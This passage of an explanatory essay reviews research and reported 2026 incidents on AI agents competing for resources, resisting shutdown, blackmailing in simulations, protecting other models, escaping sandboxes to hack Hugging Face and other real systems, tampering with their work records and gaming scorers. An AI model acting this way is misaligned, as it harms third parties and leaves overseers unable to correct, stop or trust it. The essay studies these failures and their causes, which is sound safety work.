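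In response, the developers built training tasks with hidden temptations, such as a coding job that seemed easier if the agent altered protected system files, and added examples of agents completing such tasks safely. They would have had to do this whether the agent was mining to achieve a goal or out of habit.

### Agents that fought over a server

A test by Anthropic makes the cause easier to see because the researchers set the agents' goals. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a "turf war", based on behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite a program on a shared server in a different programming language. At first, none had any information about the others, and only one version of the program could end up running. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each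 model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Some of this malware copied itself, but it was ordinary code, not a copy of the model. One agent running Opus 4.8 planned to name its script to pass for a system health monitor.

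Outcomes differed greatly between models. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended with one agent locking the others out or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent first won by force and then gave the others their access back. In many of the truces, agents removed their malicious code, apologised in written notes and asked for a human to step in. "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon," one Opus 4.8 agent wrote, referring to a hidden background program.

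In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest in which the fastest version would win. The agent working in the language Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but favoured Rust. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions to honour a deal that no user had approved. This ended the fighting, but it shows that agents can settle a conflict among themselves without anyone getting what they asked for.

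The agents in this test clearly did not aim to be rivals. They were copies of one model, and only their instructions set them against each other. Each needed the server for its job, as one would expect from the argument about instrumental goals. But the test also shows that a lack of hostile aims gives little protection to whoever is in the way. An agent running Mythos Preview thought the others might be people and noted that cutting off their access was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but it still considered doing so as an alternative to an endless conflict.

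Anthropic found a different kind of competition when agents had to share a computer system that could handle a limited number of jobs. With no way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. None of the agents was trying to harm the others. Copies of a model tend to respond to the same situation in the same way, so behavior that would be a minor problem in one agent can exhaust a shared resource when hundreds of agents do it.

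Agents can also collude at other people's expense. The researchers had between three and eight agents sell the same goods, each with instructions to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents began colluding almost immediately and had agreed minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. In a real market, this would have raised prices for customers and transferred money from them to whoever runs the agents. The collusion was again a side effect of the task each agent had been given.

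### Jobs deleted on Anthropic's own cluster

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes an incident, not part of a test, in which AI agents ended other programs. As the blogger thezvi recounts in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an employee whose AI use the company wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with access to very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the new agents to run without permission checks or monitoring. They deleted a number of other jobs on the cluster, and the disruption led the company to notice them and shut them down.

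The deletion was apparently an accident. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens, and there is no sign that the agents saw the other jobs as rivals, so it is much weaker evidence of competition than the turf war. It is more useful as evidence about supervision, because the company learned of the agents from the damage they did.

In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026). thezvi objects that Anthropic's analysis concentrates on harm an AI system intends and gives too little weight to harm it causes incidentally while pursuing something else. This objection is especially relevant to resources, because a farmer who loses her land to a data centre is harmed incidentally, as were the owners of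 the deleted jobs.

In its assessment of those cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic used the word "recklessness" for a related behaviour, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The term fits the turf war well, because the agents did harm to get a legitimate job done, but it fits ROME poorly, because mining served no part of the job.

### How a means could become an aim

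A behaviour that starts as a side effect may later become a goal. In an experiment thezvi describes from the Risk Report, Anthropic deliberately trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to chase high scores. The model then cheated more often whenever a task seemed to involve a score or a grader, including in ways it had not practised. When told that someone would check for cheating, it often tried to hide what it had done. It still behaved well when nothing in the situation resembled a score. To thezvi, cheating seemed to have partly become a goal in itself.

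The aim in that experiment was a score, not money or machines. But the same process might lead an agent to seek resources if training often rewarded it for acquiring them. To try to prevent this, Anthropic has a Claude Mythos model judge whether each training environment rewards seeking power or resources. The check is sensible, but thezvi points out that it relies on the agent doing a task in the intended way. If a task is broken or too hard, the agent may find a route that the check didn't cover. ROME's software tasks didn't call for mining, so a check of the tasks alone might well have passed them.

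## Whether models resist being shut down

Researchers can test for self-preservation by giving a model a job and then threatening to switch it off. If LeCun and Zador are right that machines have no survival instinct, the model should let the shutdown happen. Russell's coffee robot would resist only until it had delivered the coffee, while an animal would resist whether or not it had a job to finish.

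### A maths test with an interruption

Palisade Research ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that Palisade asked 13 leading models to solve a list of maths problems and to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would run a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still went on to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

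Palisade then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. According to Thorstad, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 per cent when Palisade told it to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 per cent when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for that last wording, with Grok 4's resistance rising from 93 to 97 per cent. Palisade varied the instruction's position as well as its wording, putting some versions in the user's message and others in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, which may explain the gap. If so, Grok 4 went from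 almost never resisting to almost always resisting when the instruction moved from the user's message to the system prompt.

### Google DeepMind's reply

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models didn't know which instruction took priority. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, describes how they rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect maths problems one at a time until it received the message "Done", and then submit all its answers. The third problem came with a warning that the next request would shut the model down, so a model that complied could never submit its answers.

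They used a stricter standard than Palisade. A run counted as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, so a model that saved its work first failed even if it then accepted the shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and it must comply | 84% |
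| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time under the last three conditions, in 500 runs each. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent.

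Gemini's written reasoning supports the researchers' explanation. When it failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of those runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game may assume that the real challenge is to get around the rule. In some other runs, the model made no request because it interpreted that as the way to accept shutdown. The clearer instructions therefore also explained how to comply.

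The bottom row of the table supports LeCun's point that the incentive to resist shutdown ends when the task does. The top row is weaker support for Russell, because many of the failures were attempts to save or submit work early.

A commenter under the post objected that the results are still an example of instrumental convergence. On this view, the model recognises that shutdown would defeat its goal, and a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it. Developers would then need a separate instruction for every harmful method an agent might find. One of the researchers replied that protecting an assigned task is different from a general tendency to seek survival, and that the first is enough to explain the results. A user can override a model's tendency to protect its task with a standing instruction.

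The researcher is right that this test is not good evidence of a survival instinct, but an agent that blocks its shutdown to finish a job has still partly escaped control.

Palisade answered that clearer instructions reduce resistance but often don't eliminate it, and that models in real use will often face conflicting instructions, according to Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified instructions in its own version of the test and confirmed that they worked less well than DeepMind's. Live Science reports that Palisade thought the most likely cause of the resistance was reinforcement learning that had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions. Palisade did not claim that a survival drive could explain everything.

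Thorstad points out that most of the resistance that survived explicit instructions came from one model out of 13, in a single task with nothing serious at stake. He is right about those runs, but without explicit instructions three models resisted nearly every time, and few people who give an agent a job will think to mention shutdown. A one-week replication, published on the blog of the AI safety training organisation BlueDot, suggested testing whether resistance returns under greater pressure to finish, even with clear instructions.

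### Blackmail in a simulated office

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they could read and send email without approval. The models faced replacement or a conflict between their own goal and the company's. In the best-known scenario, emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair.

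Cheung reports in *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree* that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 in 80 per cent. Fortune (2026) reports that some models misbehaved despite explicit instructions not to, though Anthropic said it had not seen such behaviour in actual use of Claude. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post noted that models in Anthropic's study seemed to resist even when nobody had given them a specific goal, and an unfinished task can't explain those cases.

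The scenario is contrived because it supplies a threat, a secret and a way to use the secret within a few emails. This combination is rare in real offices, so the 96 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often an agent would blackmail someone at work.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that earlier findings of blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Kahn (2026) writes in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the risk fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use. *SchemeArena* (2026) likewise found that an explicit long-term goal was the main trigger for covert misbehaviour in the four models it tested.

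### What changed in later models

Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in these tests. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* traces the behaviour mainly to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The safety training that followed had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations and had not corrected how the model behaved as an agent.

The researchers first trained a model on examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When they rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3 per cent. They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

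In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the texts had nothing to do with the test scenarios. The result supports Boudry's view that models continue familiar stories, since changing the training texts changed the model's behaviour. But the documents also taught principles, so the stories may not account for the whole drop.

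In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers produced the opposite change by training models on short exchanges in which an AI explained why its continued operation mattered, for instance because shutdown would lose its unfinished work. When tested in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar threats, the models argued for their own preservation. In an example that a judge model scored 8 out of 10, the model argued its case without refusing or deceiving anyone. Text alone can therefore instil such behaviour, although these researchers chose the text for that purpose.

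Anthropic's perfect scores may not predict how its models behave outside the tests. The company's report on Haiku 4.5, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, says the model often remarked that it was being tested, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real emergency. The company also found that a model can do well on tests that resemble its training without improving as much elsewhere. After training on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever resorted to blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models.

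*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., July 2026) reported other failures in newer models from several companies. In simulations, some models secretly altered work they objected to, and others helped users commit fraud. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, so they warn against using the failure rates to rank models. Still, the results show that removing blackmail did not remove every way an agent might act against the people in charge.

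### What reinforcement learning does

If reinforcement learning teaches models to put the task first, more of it might also make them more inclined to preserve themselves. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks, and a second model judges whether each answer contains reasoning associated with aims such as avoiding shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour.

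Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the models differ in many other ways. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) instead tested one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training.

| Stage of training | Share of answers judged instrumental |
| --- | --- |
| After imitating example answers | 25% |
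| After learning to prefer the better of two answers | 38% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46% |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 12% |

Most of the increase came before reinforcement learning began. Between the first and last rows, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental answers and 3 started to. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time. The decline is more reliable than the peak, because a second judge agreed with the first on 88 per cent of answers at the end but only 55 per cent at step 200. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 36 to 22 per cent over the same period.

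This is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always strengthens such tendencies. But the training rewarded answers that software could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems, and an agent that trains on long jobs has more to gain from staying on. The tests also measured what the model wrote, not what it did with tools. Earlier research on a different kind of training pointed the other way. Perez and colleagues reported in 2023 that models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more training on human ratings, according to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026).

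Anthropic deliberately trained a model, which it calls Hacker-Opus, on many tasks where cheating could earn a high score. In simulated tests, the model left its sandbox and attacked other systems to steal an answer key, according to *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026). It was also willing to tamper with the program that scored it. An answer key does not help a model stay in operation, so stealing one bears on self-preservation only indirectly. A model that pursues a score this hard might also resist an interruption that would cost it the score.

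### Judging its own replacement

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for self-preservation without asking models about it. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company compares its current AI system with a slightly better candidate. Each of 23 models judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the candidate. The researchers counted the scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when it was in that role but replacing it when it was the candidate.

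The rate exceeded 40 per cent in 13 of the 23 models. It was 78 per cent for a version of Grok 4, 61 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Random choice does not seem to explain the lower rates. It would produce a rate of 25 per cent, but also just as many reversals in the opposite direction, and those were extremely rare.

When models played the current system, they often cited the costs of switching, but they dismissed those costs when they played the candidate to replace it. Some reluctance to switch was reasonable, since a model with no stake in the decision also tended to keep the old system when the improvement was small. However, models agreed with this neutral judgment more consistently when they played the candidate than when they played the current system, so most of the bias came from resisting replacement.

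Instructions reduced the bias but did not always eliminate it. Telling one Qwen model to accept replacement lowered its bias rate from 77 to 32 per cent. In a version of the model that reasons at length before answering, the same instruction lowered the rate from 33 to 3 per cent. Describing the successor as a further-trained version of the current system also reduced the bias somewhat.

A model could produce these results without any wish to survive, by arguing for whichever side its role suggests, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and his colleagues say their measure doesn't reveal motives. A low rate also doesn't guarantee good judgment. In a follow-up with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 often agreed to give way even to models with weaker scores.

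### Protecting another model

Researchers at two University of California campuses tested whether models would protect one another. Kahn reports that they asked seven models to evaluate another model's work or manage the files containing its weights. If a model did its job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. The researchers did not tell it to prevent the shutdown, and their prompts did not stress the importance of any goal.

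All seven models tested protected another model from shutdown at least some of the time. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of working well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted more openly, refusing to do the task and arguing that the other model deserved an appeal.

Task persistence doesn't explain why the models protected another model, because doing so meant doing their assigned job badly. A fixed desire to survive doesn't explain how they treated their own shutdown either. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 1 per cent of trials when alone, but in 31 per cent when another model was present. Dawn Song, who led the research, said her team didn't know the cause. The possibilities they list include role-playing, patterns in the training text, safety training that led the models to apply the idea of harm too broadly, and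 a genuine motive to preserve AI systems.

### Four explanations compared

Researchers have offered four main explanations for resistance to shutdown. A model may persist in its assigned task, imitate stories about AI, misunderstand its instructions, or have a stable preference for continuing to exist. Each explanation implies a different prediction about when resistance should stop.

| Explanation | When the task is already finished | When the instructions clearly put shutdown first | When the model has no assigned goal |
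| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence in the task | It accepts shutdown | It resists less, but may still put the task first | It accepts shutdown |
| Imitation of stories | It resists if the situation suggests such a story | The instruction may not be enough if the story is strong | It resists if the situation suggests such a story |
| Confusion over instructions | It accepts shutdown | It accepts shutdown | It accepts shutdown |
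| Stable preference for existing | It resists | It resists unless it values obedience more | It resists |

The clearest evidence against a stable preference for continued existence comes from Google DeepMind's test of shutdown after the task. All three models had finished their work, and they complied in every run. The threat to wipe and replace the model also made no difference, although it should have increased resistance if the model valued its existence. The models could still have a weak preference for continued existence that a stronger tendency to obey outweighs.

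Confusion explains Gemini's behaviour well, but it doesn't fully explain Grok 4's. Palisade told Grok 4 to allow shutdown even at the expense of its task, which is hard to misunderstand, yet by Thorstad's account it still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Persistence in the task explains this better, especially since resistance almost disappeared once Palisade ranked shutdown above everything else.

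Imitation better explains blackmail by models without an assigned goal, and it could also explain why models protect one another. Anthropic's training experiments support it too. These explanations can also combine. A model may start to resist because its task is unfinished, then choose blackmail because an AI in a thriller would.

None of these tests can rule out a stable preference that a model hides to avoid retraining. Migliarini and his colleagues told the long-reasoning Qwen model that it was being evaluated, and its rate fell from 33 to 20 per cent. This is weak evidence of concealment, because the original rate varied by about 15 points between runs.

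Researchers would need tests that a model can't distinguish from ordinary work, or a reliable way to read its aims from its internal computations, to detect a hidden preference. Another commenter on Google DeepMind's post suggested training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt. If the model then resisted shutdown, confusion over conflicting instructions could not be the reason, because it would have received none. The experiment would still need a version in which the model had already achieved its goal, to test whether it resists only until it finishes or also to keep running.

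## Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, which neither company had intended. Researchers who test shutdown or replication create the situation themselves, so these incidents were a harder test of LeCun's prediction that AI will not escape control than any earlier experiment.

The main incidents all happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a developer asks a model to break into a practice target to find out how dangerous its skills are. The model usually has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it got in. Developers switch off the safeguards that would normally block an attack so that they can measure those skills fully, and they therefore rely heavily on the sandbox to protect everyone else.

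### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must get a flag by exploiting a specified security flaw in a program. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the instructions allowed agents to exploit only that flaw and warned that any other method would fail. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without access to the open internet.

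About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but with reduced safeguards.

Some ExploitGym tasks appear to be impossible, but persistent agents keep trying them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found that it could leave messages on an internal service the agents shared, and asked for help. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

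Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI did not run, and some searched Hugging Face for clues about how the scoring worked.

On 11 July, an agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and told the other agents. About 700 took part in the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help their peers.

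OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were looking more for information about how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious.

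### Who noticed, and when

Most of the attack was over before OpenAI knew about it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why but suspects an outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

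By then, agents had also broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. Some, running on a different research model, regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack.

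Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. Agents had been leaving one another notes since May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected them scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service, and investigators discovered that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were exchanging messages again.

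METR's investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research has limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The model made errors, and METR couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI's account describes the same broad course of events, so these limits mostly affect conclusions about why the agents acted as they did.

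### Four incidents at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company found three incidents, spanning six runs, or about one run in 23,500. In August it discovered that it had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

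This low rate is only modestly reassuring. In at least two of the incidents, the model looked elsewhere because it couldn't reach its intended target. A model that can finish its task inside the sandbox has less reason to do so.

In all four incidents, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out. The instructions also put no limits on where it could look for the flag.

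| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that its targets were real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used login details from one of them | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
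| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic had made only a preliminary assessment by September |

The package registry's security system removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

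Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test setup, saying that the models had attacked real systems because they had mistaken them for part of the exercise. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* likewise concluded that the models at both companies had stayed focused on their assigned tests and had not pursued independent goals.

In September, Anthropic partly withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. The researchers had restarted the models from points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 continued its attack even when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier transcript were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.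 Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

The internal research model had been the most encouraging case because it stopped on its own, but it kept attacking in most repeats, so it may have stopped only by luck. Opus 4.7 did better than its original behaviour suggested, becoming much less likely to proceed when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

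### A real target in a British test

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar case in July, when it asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. It also invented people to press the maintainer to accept the code. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the attack failed. In all, the institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs.

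The institute and Anthropic published further findings on 23 October. In repeat runs of the test, Mythos 5 continued even when the institute told it that the target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test and might be harmed, and it often acknowledged the risk before continuing. A mistaken belief that everything is simulated can't fully explain this behaviour.

When the run was repeated from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the model, and developers may be able to reduce it. But Anthropic's tests before release had not shown how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

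At the end of August, METR (2026) said it had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders in a first scan of its own evaluations.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI said it would put several independent barriers around its research systems and monitor the models' written reasoning. To test how much its customer safeguards would have helped, it ran preliminary experiments in which agents using a commercial product's harness and standing instructions were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

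A hundredfold reduction is a large improvement, but it would still leave about seven of the 700 agents in the original incident. In that incident, a single agent found a way in and told the rest.

Anthropic reported that in a simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the systems as simulated, based on that reasoning.

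The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped its network restrictions during a training run and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

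Outside scrutiny also increased. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees in October. In November, METR published a report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The report was separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

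### LeCun's explanation

LeCun blames the companies' engineering. He told Fortune on 1 October, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do" (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and said many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

He is largely right about the sandboxes. OpenAI restarted its tests days after discovering that agents had taken control of a shared service. Anthropic and its testing partner failed to check whether machines that were supposed to be offline could reach the internet. Ordinary care would probably have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and OpenAI could have stopped its agents in June.

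But OpenAI's agents did not do exactly what they were asked, because their instructions allowed one method and they used others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security. LeCun's description fits Anthropic's incidents better, because Claude's instructions were to attack something and did not specify which systems were off limits.

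LeCun could reply that the agents did what their training had rewarded, and OpenAI found evidence for this. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. OpenAI also found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Companies are responsible for what they reward, as Dignum argues, but if this explanation is right, part of the fault is in the model, and a better sandbox can't correct it.

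LeCun's own proposal for future AI, called objective-driven AI, also implies that sandboxes aren't enough. Its guardrails are meant to keep an AI from choosing a plan to break into someone's computer, even when nothing external would block the break-in. ExploitGym's rules were only text in the agents' instructions, and hundreds of agents disregarded them.

### Whether the agents lacked judgement

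Archer (2026) offers a philosophical explanation in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra. Archer and Suhendra see a contradiction in the rogue AI that people fear, a system with general intelligence that carries out a harmless request so literally that it ruins everything else. A chess program can pursue its goal blindly because its world contains only chess. To be competent in the real world, they argue, an intelligence must be able to stop when things go wrong and ask whether its plan still makes sense.

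One account of the incidents describes language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever story the context has started and can't recognize when the story itself is absurd. An agent given a hacking exercise therefore keeps acting as if it is in one. On this account, the incidents are evidence of the limits of AI's generality, not of a rebellion.

This fits Mythos 5 well. Early in its run, the model wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then found reasons to believe it was in a simulation. The theory fits the internal research model less well, because that model questioned its plan and stopped, though it rarely did so in repeat runs. Archer and Suhendra could answer that stopping also continues the story, but then the theory wouldn't predict whether a model will stop or carry on.

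Archer and Suhendra's claim that general intelligence would bring better judgement is also doubtful. Being able to question a plan helps only if the agent cares about the objections. A burglar can reflect on a plan, understand exactly what the owner would think of it, and still go ahead. Even if they are right about today's models, the agents were still general enough to break into Hugging Face.

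### Unrequested means to an assigned end

The theory of instrumental goals explains much of what the agents gathered. Nobody asked them to get internet access, administrator accounts or other people's login details, but all of these seemed useful for passing a test. Mythos 5 also looked for money, but only to buy a phone number, which it thought it needed to get an email address for publishing its package. It tried to use payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider and carried on with the task.

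Some of OpenAI's agents also tampered with the records of their own work. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those it examined, although every case it found was a small-scale test. The reasoning METR read was always about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. This is somewhat reassuring, but the same technique could hide an agent's actions from a person who relied on those records.

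However, the agents did not protect their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to crash their machine or make them fail, because the results might help others cheat. Under pressure from the others, one agent concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had a lot of working time left, but it had already seen its flag in a way it thought would disqualify it.

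This is further evidence against a survival instinct. It also partly fits the instrumental argument, since an agent that believes its task is lost has little reason to keep running. But that argument doesn't explain why the agent would help strangers pass their tests, which did nothing for its own score. OpenAI thinks the behaviour began when the models generalised from training that rewarded collaboration. If so, the attack came from a learned habit as well as from reasoning about means and ends.

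LeCun, Archer and Suhendra, and those who think instrumental goals were involved can all agree that the agents were trying to finish a test. None of these explanations requires the agents to have wanted to dominate. They disagree about whether better engineering around the model would be enough.

### Whether better sandboxes would be enough

A single weak barrier isn't enough, and OpenAI now recommends several independent ones. If a sandbox has three independent barriers that each stop 99 attempts in 100, an attempt to get through all three will succeed one time in a million. But if 30,000 agents make ten attempts each, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 26 per cent.

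Agents are far more likely to get through if they can work on one barrier at a time and share what they learn. They would then need about 100 attempts per barrier on average, or 300 in all. OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries in this way, so keeping agents from communicating may matter as much as adding another barrier.

These numbers are calculated as if the barriers stay the same while agents keep trying. But defenders can also find and repair weaknesses, and OpenAI plans regular automated attacks on its own systems to do so. LeCun's jet-engine comparison applies because the companies found and fixed specific faults. The comparison is weaker if the next model can find flaws that the last one couldn't, and OpenAI's agents found several that nobody had known about.

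A developer could also cut a sandbox off completely. That may suit a hacking test, but many useful agents need to install software, read websites or send messages. Once customers give an agent that access, their safety depends more on monitoring and on how the agent behaves when nothing blocks it.

### How far this was from loss of control

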